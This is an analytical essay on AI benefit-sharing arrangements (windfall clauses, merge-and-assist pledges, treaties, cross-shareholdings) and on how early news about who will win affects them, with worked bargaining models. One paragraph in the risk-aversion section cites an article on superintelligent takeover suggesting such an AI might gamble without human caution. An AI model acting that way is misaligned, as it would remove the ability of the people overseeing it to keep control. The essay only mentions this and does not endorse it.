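Later work weakens the result. Kolstad and Ulph point out that no more than three countries would join a treaty in this kind of model, so Na and Shin's treaty includes everyone only because they assumed a world of three countries. Finus and Pintassilgo, in their own *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, allow any number of countries. With four or more, three countries sign if they negotiate in ignorance and two sign if they already know their positions. Early news still does harm, but the harm is small in a world of dozens of countries, because even the larger treaty covers only three of them. Fujita, in *The Effects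 of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extended the model beyond three countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

Finus and Pintassilgo's most important change is to let members pay each other. In the example above, the three countries get 54 in total if all of them join, and the payoffs each could get by leaving add up to only 51. The country with a benefit of 3 can therefore pay the country with a benefit of 1 between 10.5 and 13.5 units, and all three will stay even though they know their positions. With such payments, the treaty that forms after the news has at least three members, and more than three if there are nine or more countries. If there are at least ten, total welfare is higher when the news comes first. Finus and Pintassilgo explain that differences between countries then become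 an advantage, because countries that would otherwise cut emissions by very unequal amounts can save a lot by dividing the cuts at lower cost.

Payments can save this treaty because it nearly doubles the countries' total payoff, leaving a gain to share. A and B's deal only divided a fixed amount, so payments couldn't save it.

The effect of early news also depends on what countries are uncertain about. Finus and Pintassilgo consider a case in which all countries benefit equally from pollution cuts but don't know by how much. Early news then doesn't change how many countries join, and it helps them choose the right amount to cut. If countries are uncertain about who can cut pollution cheaply, early news makes the treaty smaller unless members can pay each other, but it also lets members assign more of the cuts to those who can make them cheaply.

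Kolstad and Ulph also studied damage that is the same for every country, but they concluded that learning usually reduces welfare. In their model, each country either pollutes or doesn't. Suppose polluting brings a country a benefit of 1 but does damage *d* to each of ten countries. A group will stop polluting only if its size multiplied by *d* is at least 1. Each treaty is the smallest group that meets this condition, because its members know that if any of them left, the rest would start polluting again.

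If the damage from pollution, *d*, is 0.15, seven countries sign the treaty, and if it is 0.65, only two do. If countries know only that these values are equally likely, they go by the average of 0.4, and three sign. Each member gives up 1 by not polluting and saves the world 10*d*. When countries learn *d* before signing, the treaty is therefore worth 3.5 if damage is low and 11 if it is high, or 7.25 on average. Without the news, it is worth 9 on average. Learning *d* first raises the average number of members from 3 to 4.5, but the extra members join when damage is low and each does less good, so counting signatories can give the wrong answer about whether news helps. Kolstad and Ulph find an exception. If low damage is likely enough, learning *d* after joining but before deciding whether to pollute can lead to a larger and better treaty.

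The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much countries can cut emissions after signing. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, countries can cut by any amount, and three sign however large the damage turns out to be. In Kolstad and Ulph's model, cuts are all or nothing, so news about the damage changes how many members a treaty needs. It isn't obvious which assumption is more realistic. Neither model is evidence of how governments behave, but together they make it hard to believe that ignorance generally helps treaties. Ignorance helps most reliably if the news would reveal which country gains least and the others can't compensate that country.

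### COVAX

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, nobody knew which vaccines would work. In 2020 the World Health Organization, the vaccine-buying alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set up COVAX, which would invest in many candidates and share out doses of whichever ones succeeded. Donors would pay for 92 poorer economies, while richer countries would pay for their own doses and could order enough to vaccinate 10% to 50% of their populations. Gavi presented COVAX to richer countries as insurance in case their separate vaccine purchases failed.

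By late September 2020, 64 richer economies had joined, including Britain, Canada and the members of the European Union, and China followed in October. Russia stayed out, as did the United States until Joe Biden became president in January 2021.

But the richest participants had also been buying vaccines directly from the manufacturers. Britain and the United States made deals for AstraZeneca's vaccine in May 2020, and by mid-August Britain had ordered more than 300 million doses of six different candidates for about 67 million people. COVAX had to compete with these orders for the limited early supply. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered only about half of that. Direct orders were one cause of the shortfall. Another was that India, where COVAX's main early supplier was based, restricted exports in the spring of 2021 as its own cases soared.

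The order of events doesn't fit the Hirshleifer effect. On 9 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced the first large trial results showing that a vaccine worked. By then, rich countries had placed their biggest early orders months before. When those countries were deciding how much to rely on COVAX, they did not yet know the results, so it should have been the best time to share the risk.

Self-interest better explains the rich countries' behaviour. A rich country could insure itself against backing the wrong vaccine by buying several, so it had little need for a pool. It also knew that its money would put it near the front of the queue. There was uncertainty about which vaccine would succeed, but hardly any about which countries could pay. The rich countries were therefore much like Buchanan and Tullock's dominant group.

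COVAX did provide some insurance to rich countries. Canada, which had ordered more doses per person than any other country, still took some from COVAX in early 2021 when its own deliveries were slow. Once it was known which vaccines worked, most of what rich countries gave to the pool was charity. In June 2021, when several G7 countries expected to have more doses than they needed, the group promised about a billion over the following year.

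### Promises made before a win

People may promise to give away more of their winnings if asked before they know whether they have won, even if they get no insurance in return. Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2019), in *Ex-ante commitments to "give if you win" exceed donations after a win*, asked people to give part of a small lottery prize to charity. Some decided before the draw what they would give if they won, and others decided afterwards. Across five experiments with 1,363 participants, those who decided before the draw were 23% more likely to promise something and promised 25% more.

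Standard theory predicts no difference, because a promise to give if you win costs nothing unless you win. Kellner and colleagues note that the result could come from loss aversion, since parting with money hurts more once it feels like yours, or from a wish to appear generous. The experiments used small prizes, and AI developers would have lawyers and shareholders to advise them, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. But the result suggests that news could reduce what a developer is willing to give away even if the developer isn't risk-averse.

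### AI developers and the vaccine buyers

None of these cases involved rivals who nearly signed a deal to share a prize and then dropped it because news revealed the winner. This isn't strong evidence against the effect, because agreements that news prevents leave few records. The best measurement of the loss comes from health insurance, but health insurance pools thousands of mostly separate risks. Two AI rivals would have only each other to insure them, against a single risk that makes one rich exactly when the other is poor.

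COVAX is the most similar case, since a few powerful participants had to decide whether to rely on a pool or on their own resources. AI companies and their investors can protect themselves somewhat as the vaccine buyers did, by investing in more than one developer. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, although all three also develop their own AI models. A successful investment would partly make up for losing the race, so there is less need for a benefit-sharing agreement whether or not the news comes early.

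The United States and China can't easily buy stakes in each other's leading AI companies, so an agreement could offer them insurance they can't get any other way. Countries with no AI industry are more like the 92 poorer economies. They already know they won't win, and they have little to offer the countries that might.

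## Windfall clauses, merge-and-assist pledges and resource-sharing treaties: what each one insures

In the example of A and B, the winner paid the loser, but most proposals for sharing the gains from AI don't work this way. Under a windfall clause the winner pays good causes, and under a merge-and-assist pledge the developer that is behind helps the one that is ahead. The winner pays the loser only under a resource-sharing treaty or a cross-shareholding, in which rival companies own parts of each other. The arrangements therefore protect different people, and different news would stop a party from signing each one.

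| Arrangement | Who gives what | Who receives it | Trigger | What it insures against | News that would prevent signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A hugely profitable developer gives away part of its profits | Good causes, through a separate fund | Yearly profits above a set share of world output | Loss of work or income to AI; for a rival, defeat, so far as it values the spending | A windfall is likely or close, whoever earns it |
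| Merge-and-assist pledge | A developer that is behind gives its staff, computing power and independence | A safety-conscious rival that is ahead | A forecast that the rival will probably succeed soon | A rushed and dangerous end to the race | The developer making the pledge is behind |
| Resource-sharing treaty | The state that pulls ahead gives up income or resources | The other signatories | Whatever the treaty specifies, such as a gap in income | Defeat | Which state will pull ahead |
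| Cross-shareholding | Each company gives up part of its profits | The rival that owns the shares | None, since owners always share in profits | Defeat | Which company will win, if nearly certain |

### The windfall clause and its price

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest counting a company's profits as a windfall once they reach 1% of world output in a year. They found no company that had ever earned so much. Their sample schedule works like income tax brackets. A company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If its profits were 2% of world output, it would give away about a tenth of them. Payments in the second bracket would raise little money, but they would test the system early and make it harder for the company to claim later that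 it never meant to be bound.

When *The Windfall Clause* set out its payment schedule, the only company profitable enough to owe anything was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned 0.06% of world output in 2018. AI has since made some companies profitable enough to owe payments. World output was roughly $117 trillion in 2025, so payments would begin at profits of about $117 billion and the 20% rate at about $1.2 trillion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $160 billion before tax that year, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, earned about $140 billion in its year to January 2026. Alphabet would have owed around $400 million, and its profits would have to grow more than sevenfold to count as a windfall. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money in 2025 and would have owed nothing.

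The legal argument for the clause depends on the distance from the threshold. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars looks like a breach of that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts should judge the promise by what it could be expected to cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. He made more than $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, which would have been absurd pay for running a company that size, but nobody could have known in 2005 how much they would be worth.

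One estimate of a windfall clause's cost assumes a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments were worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of having to make them cost about $650 million. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015.

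News can therefore weaken the legal case for signing without revealing anything about who will win, although O'Keefe and colleagues don't work this out. Suppose five companies have equal chances and the probability that one of them earns a windfall rises from 5% to 50%. Each company's own chance rises from 1% to 10%, and the expected cost of signing rises to $6.5 billion. News about timing can matter even more. If each company's chance stays at 1% but the windfall is 10 years away instead of 41, the expected cost is about $17 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues do say that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign, and that signing could breach the directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent. For this reason they call their project time-sensitive.

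This problem differs from the Hirshleifer effect. If A and B learned that the prize was larger or closer than they had thought, but not who would win it, they would have more reason to insure each other. The same news would make a windfall clause less attractive, because the money goes to someone else.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest keeping the expected cost equal across companies by letting those with better chances of a windfall promise a smaller share. But a company ten times as likely to earn a windfall would then promise only a tenth as much, so the companies most likely to pay into the fund would pay the least if a windfall came. They also point out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't expect a windfall soon, since its directors would otherwise have refused. If campaigners ask every developer to sign and one refuses, the refusal might therefore reveal that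 it expects a windfall, when the campaigners wanted agreements signed before any such news came out.

### What a leading company might still gain by signing

A company has reasons to sign besides insuring itself against defeat. O'Keefe and colleagues mention goodwill among customers and the loyalty of researchers who want to work for a responsible employer, benefits that would begin at once, while any large payments would come much later. They also think governments would press hard to tax or seize a company's windfall profits, particularly if AI had put many people out of work. A company that had already promised to share might avoid the worst of that pressure.

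News that a company is ahead doesn't remove that last reason to share and probably strengthens it, because a clear leader has more to fear from governments than a company that might never earn anything. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière made so much money from uranium in the Belgian Congo that its profits became a political liability. In 1946, when it already knew it had profited, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

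A windfall clause best insures people who might lose their jobs to AI. They pay no premium, so they have no reason to refuse, whatever they learn. A losing rival benefits only to the extent that it values the donations. In the earlier example, suppose that A and B both sign, that the winner donates 20 of its 100 units, and that each of them values a donated unit as much as half a unit of its own, whoever donates it. The winner is then as well off as if it had 90 units and the loser as if it had 35, which gives an average value of about 7.70, compared with 7.5 if they don't sign. If they value a donated unit at only a fifth of a unit of their own, the average falls to 7.28 and the clause is a bad deal as insurance. For small donations, the clause breaks even when they value a donated unit at a third of their own. Some people might value cures for diseases that highly, but most shareholders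 probably wouldn't. How much the loser values the winner's donations also affects how hard developers race, and at least one formal model of the clause includes this as a variable.

### Who would spend the money, and who would invest

A loser will value the donations less if the winner decides how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues want a separate body to receive the money, and suggest it could publish the reasons for its decisions, accept outside review and let the public elect some of its decision-makers. But they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending, to encourage them to sign.

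*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a reply to the proposal, argues that in practice the company's managers would control the fund. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and would normally receive 10% of its profits. If the clause takes half of the profits, the executive keeps only 5% for personal use but can direct the 50% in the fund to causes they like. Many technology executives have strong political interests and might well prefer this arrangement, so winning would be worth more to them. Losing would also be worse. The losing executives probably own some of the winner's shares through ordinary investments, and the clause would take half of their profits from those shares and spend it on causes they might oppose. If they did oppose those causes, the winner's donations would have negative value to them, and the clause would make the race more intense.

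One commenter replied that the original proposals pay the money into a trust that the developer doesn't control. The essayist answered that no company had set up a binding trust and that managers would have a lot of say in the design of one. The essayist also expected little from supervision by company boards, because many founders have shares with extra votes or boards full of friends. The essay proposes that all developers name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by paying an equal amount of cash to every person in the world. This seems to answer the objection, since a losing executive would no longer care whose donations they were. But rivals would have to agree on the beneficiaries before any of them wins, and they may find it harder to agree once one of them expects to be the donor.

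Investors are a second obstacle. If two companies have equal chances of a windfall and only one has signed, an investor would rather own the one that can keep all of it. The more responsible company might then raise less money and fall behind. O'Keefe and colleagues think this concern is valid, and suggest paying the donations in shares instead of cash and letting the company issue new shares whose owners would have first claim on the windfall. New investors would then lose nothing, but the cost would fall on someone else. If it falls on existing shareholders, they have a reason to oppose signing, and if it falls on the good causes, a company can shrink its promise by issuing more new shares.

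As long as a windfall is very unlikely, none of this should much affect what investors will pay. It matters more as the windfall gets closer, so investors will become more reluctant at about the same time as the lawyers. If all the companies signed together, that would solve the problem, because none would be at a disadvantage.

Taxes are another problem for the clause, which counts profits before tax. American companies can normally deduct donations only up to 10% of taxable income. If governments raised taxes sharply on AI profits, a company in the top bracket could owe more in taxes and donations than it had earned. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* points out that counting profits after tax would prevent this.

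### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known merge-and-assist pledge is in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but the Charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

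The Charter doesn't offer OpenAI anything in return for assisting a rival, such as a share of the rival's profits or a say in its decisions. The pledge is meant to benefit everyone by avoiding a late-stage race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI also says it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to achieve it. An organisation that cared only about that mission would lose little by keeping the pledge, but its investors could lose nearly everything.

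Early news therefore affects a merge-and-assist pledge and a windfall clause in opposite ways. A developer that learns it is ahead can happily sign the pledge, because it will never have to help, while one that learns it is behind has a reason to refuse. Before either knows which is ahead, two developers might exchange pledges, each accepting the risk of having to help the other for the chance of being helped. To insure both developers properly, the pledges would also have to give the helper a share of the proceeds.

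But the merge-and-assist pledge can't work unless OpenAI knows who is ahead. A windfall clause can rely on a company's accounts, which show after the event whether it has earned a windfall. OpenAI would have to recognise the leader as much as two years before anyone succeeded, using information that the leader may be keeping secret. It would also have to decide whether the leader is safety-conscious enough, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the leader isn't. If developers hid their progress from each other to keep everyone willing to sign, they would make the pledge impossible to carry out. Their progress has to become known after the pledge is made but before the race ends.

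A late deal to merge might still be possible, because the loser's help can be valuable to the winner. Suppose A knows it will beat B to a prize of 100 units, but racing carries a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With square-root utility, A values its position at 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as a sure 64 units. If B could remove the danger by stopping and helping, A could pay B up to 36 units and be no worse off. News of who is ahead doesn't prevent this deal, because removing the danger creates a gain for them to divide, as with payments between members of a climate treaty.

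Whether OpenAI's pledge still stands is unclear. According to Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* report, Dario Amodei made the pledge his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Amodei then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, one of the rivals to which the pledge might apply. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the same report as saying that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the demand, but that as the deal was closing Amodei found it let Microsoft block any merger. Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. If the report is right, an outside investor could stop OpenAI from carrying out at least the merger half of the pledge about a year after OpenAI made it.

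*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which OpenAI published in April 2026, doesn't repeat the Charter's merge-and-assist pledge. Altman says only that OpenAI expects to sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. But the new principles don't mention the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the pledge intact. Altman also promises that the company will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, yet he doesn't explain the omission. OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever announced that a rival had met the pledge's condition.

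Another promise that depended on AGI appears to have ended the next day, 27 April, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who traced its wording through OpenAI's public statements. For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. A weakness of both promises is that someone has to judge how close AGI is, and the companies in a position to judge have a lot of money at stake in the answer.

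### Treaties and cross-shareholdings

No states have signed a treaty to divide the gains from AI, so there is no standard form. The parties would have to decide what to measure, how large a lead triggers payment and how much the leader pays. The leader's government would probably have to tax its AI companies to raise the money. A simple version would measure national income and have the richer state pay the poorer one a fixed fraction of the difference.

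The fraction needn't be large. If A and B agree that the winner will pay a quarter of the 75-unit gap between them, the winner keeps 81.25 units and the loser has 43.75. Each side's expected utility is then about 7.81, compared with 7.5 under no agreement and 7.91 under an equal split, so the deal provides about three-quarters of the insurance benefit of an equal split. It also leaves the winner with nearly twice as much as the loser, which might make the treaty easier to sign and would preserve some reason to develop the technology.

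Two companies could get the same result by each taking a 25% stake in the other. The winner would keep three-quarters of its own 100 units and receive a quarter of the loser's 25, which also comes to 81.25. They wouldn't need to define a windfall or AGI, because the shares would pay out in proportion to profits at every level.

A share exchange is also less fragile when news is only partial, because the price can adjust. If a test result makes A somewhat more likely to win, A won't exchange a quarter of itself for a quarter of B, but it might accept a larger stake in B. Once everyone is nearly sure that A will win, B's shares are worth little and there is hardly any risk left to share.

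Existing stakes between rival developers are mostly one-sided. Anthropic has no stake in Google comparable to Google's stake in Anthropic. Anthropic sold its shares for money it needed to compete, so its protection against losing was the cash it received up front.

Outsiders could get the same protection by buying shares in AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a proposal for a public fund that would do this and give people dividends and votes. This would suit countries with no AI industry, since it doesn't rely on a future winner's promise. But the fund would have to pay for the shares now, whereas a windfall clause costs its recipients nothing. Companies could also limit the fund's stake with a "poison pill", which makes it very expensive for a buyer to acquire more than about 10% to 15% of the shares. A small stake would carry little influence, but it would be easier to get and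 enough for insurance alone.

### Commitments in 2025 and 2026

No AI developer or government has publicly committed to sharing its gains with a rival. The largest recent commitment is OpenAI's to its own charitable foundation. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and dropped its cap on investors' returns, the foundation received a stake in the new for-profit company, and it will receive more if the company's value reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says the foundation will be able to give away more as the company succeeds, and will start with a $25 billion commitment, partly for curing diseases. In March 2026, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation was starting to use the money.

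OpenAI's foundation works much like a windfall clause without a threshold. Its stake in the company gains value with any success, so nobody has to decide whether profits are extraordinary. As with a windfall clause, rivals benefit only if they like what the foundation does. Critics can also object that people close to OpenAI will choose the causes it funds.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of the reported terms concern sharing profits.

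*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of policy said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Within days, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), alleging that they had agreed to slow down AI in violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need a waiver from competition law and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

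The lawsuit may fail, but sharing profits would strengthen such a case, because companies that each receive part of the other's profits have less reason to compete. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* lists investors in all AGI companies as possible recipients of a windfall, since this might reduce the incentive to race, but says it would probably break competition law. Giving to charity is legally safer, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, accepts that rivals can cooperate on social responsibility without harming competition. This may partly explain why companies promise to give to good causes, which makes the promises poor insurance for the companies themselves. Competition law wouldn't stop two governments from signing a treaty, and a government could also give its own companies permission to share.

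## How much a sharing agreement is worth as the odds of winning change

Two governments would probably have to negotiate a treaty while their odds of winning were shifting. The examples with A and B covered only the extremes, in which the parties either had no idea who would win or knew for certain. Most news, such as a strong test result or a new restriction on chip exports, only makes one side somewhat more likely to win. Forethought has a simple model of how much the parties can still gain from an agreement at any odds.

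### Forethought's model

Suppose that, without an agreement, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both sides agree that the United States wins with probability *p*. Each side cares about orders of magnitude, as Bob did, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, which is 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Racing therefore gives the United States an expected utility of 4*p* and China 4(1 − *p*).

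The certainty equivalent of the race is therefore 10^(4*p*) units for the United States and 10^(4(1 − *p*)) for China, and each side would accept any guaranteed amount above that. If the two sides divide the 10,000 units instead of racing for them, the surplus is whatever remains after each has received its certainty equivalent:

*S*(*p*) = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

At even odds, each side would settle for anything over 100 units, even though racing would bring it about 5,000 on average. That leaves 9,800 units to divide. The surplus shrinks as one side becomes the favourite:

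| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Increasing the favourite's chance of winning by the first 25 percentage points removes less than a tenth of the surplus, while going from 95% to 99% removes three-quarters of what is left. This is because each extra point raises the amount the favourite demands by almost 10%, which is almost 10 units when the demand is 100 and almost 600 when it is 6,000.

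An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which has a utility of about 3.7. The United States prefers this to racing if 4*p* is below 3.7, which means its chance of winning is under about 92%. The same limit applies to China, so an even split suits both sides only if the American chance is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but the split has to be uneven. If the United States has a 99% chance, it will insist on at least 91% of the resources, while China would accept as little as about 0.01%. In this model, some agreement is possible until the result is certain.

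### Why the surplus falls on average as news arrives

A side that is behind might want to wait in the hope that the odds will improve. Forethought shows that news reduces the surplus on average, whatever the odds are today. The proof combines two facts. The first is that if both sides are rational, today's estimate of *p* must equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. If they expected the estimate to rise, they would already have raised it. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.) The second is that the surplus curve bends downwards everywhere, since its second derivative,

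*S*″(*p*) = −16 (ln 10)² (10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))),

is always negative. A move towards even odds therefore adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them takes off.

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, so the surplus from an agreement is 8,409 units, and tomorrow's news will change that chance to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,353 or 6,016, which is 7,685 on average.

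This doesn't yet show that both sides want to sign today, because the favourite might get a larger share by waiting. Forethought finds that it would if the two sides always divide the surplus in the same proportions. Suppose they always divide it equally. If they sign today, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211. If they wait, China gets either 4,692 or 3,011, a gamble it values at 3,759, and the United States gets either 5,308 or 6,989. The United States values its gamble at 6,091, so it would rather wait.

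But China can offer a better deal today by giving the United States 6,148 units, the average of what the United States would get by waiting, and keeping 3,852, its own average. Each side then gets for certain the average of the gamble it would otherwise face, so each prefers to sign. This works however they would have divided the surplus later, as long as both are risk-averse and agree about the odds. Forethought reaches the same conclusion from the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain freely and pay each other will reach a deal whenever one would benefit them both.

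### What partial news costs

The fall in surplus when news arrives is a misleading measure of the harm. If news makes one side a 90% favourite, the surplus drops from 9,800 units to 6,016, a loss of 39%. But the news doesn't destroy those units. Most of them become part of what the favourite can insist on, and before the news each side had an even chance of becoming the favourite.

A better measure is each side's certainty equivalent, before the news, for hearing it and then making whatever deal is still possible. With no news, each side gets 5,000 units from an even split. Forethought doesn't calculate the figure with news, but we can derive it from the model if we make an assumption about how the two sides bargain.

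The simplest assumption is that the two sides split the surplus equally. A 90% favourite then gets 3,981 + 3,008 = 6,989 units, and the other side gets 3,011. Before the news, each side has an even chance of either amount, which gives it a certainty equivalent of about 4,590. That is about 8% less than the 5,000 it would get without the news, a much smaller loss than the fall in the surplus suggests.

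Another common assumption is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility over having no deal. This favours the side with the better odds, because the other side's prospects without a deal are so poor that even a small amount adds a lot to its utility. The favourite gets 8,847 units and the other side 1,153, so each side's certainty equivalent before the news is about 3,190 units.

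| Favourite's chance after the news | Surplus | Each side's certainty equivalent before the news, if they agree on the most equal terms the favourite would accept | If they halve the surplus | With Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no news) | 9,800 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 75% | 8,990 | 5,000 | 4,980 | 4,410 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 5,000 | 4,590 | 3,190 |
| 99% | 879 | 2,830 | 2,050 | 1,230 |
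| 100% | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On any of these assumptions, even news that makes one side a 99% favourite leaves both sides far better off than full revelation does. But the outcome depends heavily on how the two sides bargain. If the favourite can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the other side gets barely more than it would expect from racing. The certainty equivalent before the news is then only about 316 for a 75% favourite and 158 for a 90% favourite, so partial news does almost as much harm as certainty would.

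When the favourite has a 90% chance of winning, the news does harm only through the terms of the agreement. The favourite would still accept an even split if it couldn't get more, so the news would do no harm if the parties were sure to agree on one. Two states that can't yet agree on a full treaty might therefore gain from a more modest agreement, such as a principle of equal division for later talks. At 99%, such a principle isn't enough, because the favourite would rather race than accept half.

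### Who is risk-averse?

The size of the surplus depends on the assumption that both sides have logarithmic utility. If both were risk-neutral, there would be no surplus at any odds, so early news could not destroy any.

Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption. At even odds, it implies that the United States would accept 101 units, about 1% of the future's resources, in preference to a 50% chance of nearly all of them. This is a little less strange than it sounds, because Forethought supposes that each side holds only 10 units today, but it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to it. With the square-root utility that A and B had, each side would want at least 2,550 units, or about a quarter of the total, which seems more realistic. The surplus is then half as large at even odds, and it falls faster:

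| Attitudes to risk | Surplus when the favourite's chance is 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both logarithmic | 9,800 | 6,016 | 879 |
| Both square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 193 |
| Favourite risk-neutral, other side logarithmic | 4,900 | 997 | 99 |
| Both risk-neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With square-root utility, an even split suits both sides only when each side's chance of winning is between about 30% and 70%. The range also narrows if losing is less bad. With logarithmic utility, if the loser keeps 1,000 units and the total is therefore 11,000, the surplus at even odds is about 4,680 and an even split suits both sides between 26% and 74%. Forethought's window of 8% to 92% therefore applies to a contest in which the loser is left with almost nothing and cares a great deal about that.

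As with Annie and Bob, one risk-averse party is enough for an agreement. But the third row of the table shows much less to gain if the favourite is the one that doesn't mind risk.

The case for risk aversion is strongest for states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and they could negotiate instead. He assumes that state leaders are either risk-neutral or risk-averse, since they normally want to keep the territory and power they have. A leader who liked risk would keep taking gambles until the state was gone, and Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. He also notes that if both sides are risk-averse, there are settlements that both prefer to a war even if fighting costs nothing, as in Forethought's model.

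Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* similarly claims that people are wary of betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and that states rarely risk all their territory to gain another 10%. The second example is weaker evidence of risk aversion, because even a risk-neutral state would refuse that bet unless its chance of winning was above about 91%. The article mainly argues that a superintelligent AI might not share this caution, in which case it would have little reason to want insurance.

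The founders of AI companies are harder to judge. Someone with most of their wealth in one company has a financial reason to insure against its failure, but many founders are so rich that losing the race would barely change how they live. They might care more about influence over the technology, and a founder who thinks rivals would misuse it might consider half the influence much less than half as good as all of it. Founders have also shown that they will take large gambles.

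Shareholders have the least to insure, since many also own stakes in rival companies. Even a shareholder who owns only one of the rivals may be close to risk-neutral with enough other wealth. Suppose two investors with logarithmic utility each have 100,000 units in other assets, and each owns one of two competing companies. Each values an even chance of winning at about 4,880 units, compared with an average payoff of 5,000, so the surplus from an agreement falls from 9,800 to about 240.

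Directors who serve diversified shareholders therefore have little financial reason to sign an agreement with a rival, whether or not early news arrives. If the Hirshleifer effect matters in AI, it probably matters more between the United States and China than between OpenAI and Google, because the losing country's citizens would bear most of the cost.

### When both sides expect to win

Forethought assumes the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose instead that each thinks its own chance of winning is *q*. Each then demands at least 10^(4*q*) units, and no division of 10,000 units can satisfy both if *q* is above about 92%. Below that, a deal is possible even with a surprising amount of overconfidence. If each side is 90% sure it will win, at least one of them must be badly wrong, but their demands add up to only 7,962 units, leaving 2,038.

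In Fearon's example, two states are bargaining over $100, and either can start a war that would cost each side $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain that it would win, each demands at least $80, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

But Fearon doesn't think optimism is a complete explanation. Two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, they must have different information, be biased, or differ in their ability to make sense of a complicated situation. They also know there is only one true probability, and therefore that some deal is better than war, even if they can't find it. They could look for it by sharing what they know, but each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms.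 AI developers are in a similar position, because each knows more than its rivals about its unreleased systems.

The 92% limit applies only if the parties stop racing and divide the resources in fixed proportions. They could instead race and agree that the winner will pay the loser. Suppose each side is 95% sure of winning, and the winner must hand over 5% of the total. By its own estimate, each side then has a 95% chance of 9,500 units and a 5% chance of 501. It values that as much as a guaranteed 8,200 units, compared with 6,310 for racing without an agreement. Each side expects to make the payment, but accepts it in exchange for protection against a disaster that it considers unlikely.

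When A and B each believed it had a 60% chance of winning, they would have refused an equal split, but both would have preferred a smaller deal, in which the winner pays the loser about 13 units, to no deal. If each had been more than two-thirds sure of winning, no payment would have suited them both. In Forethought's model, the corresponding figure is about 99.99%, because losing is much worse there. A promise to pay after winning is harder to enforce than a division that prevents anyone from getting so far ahead.

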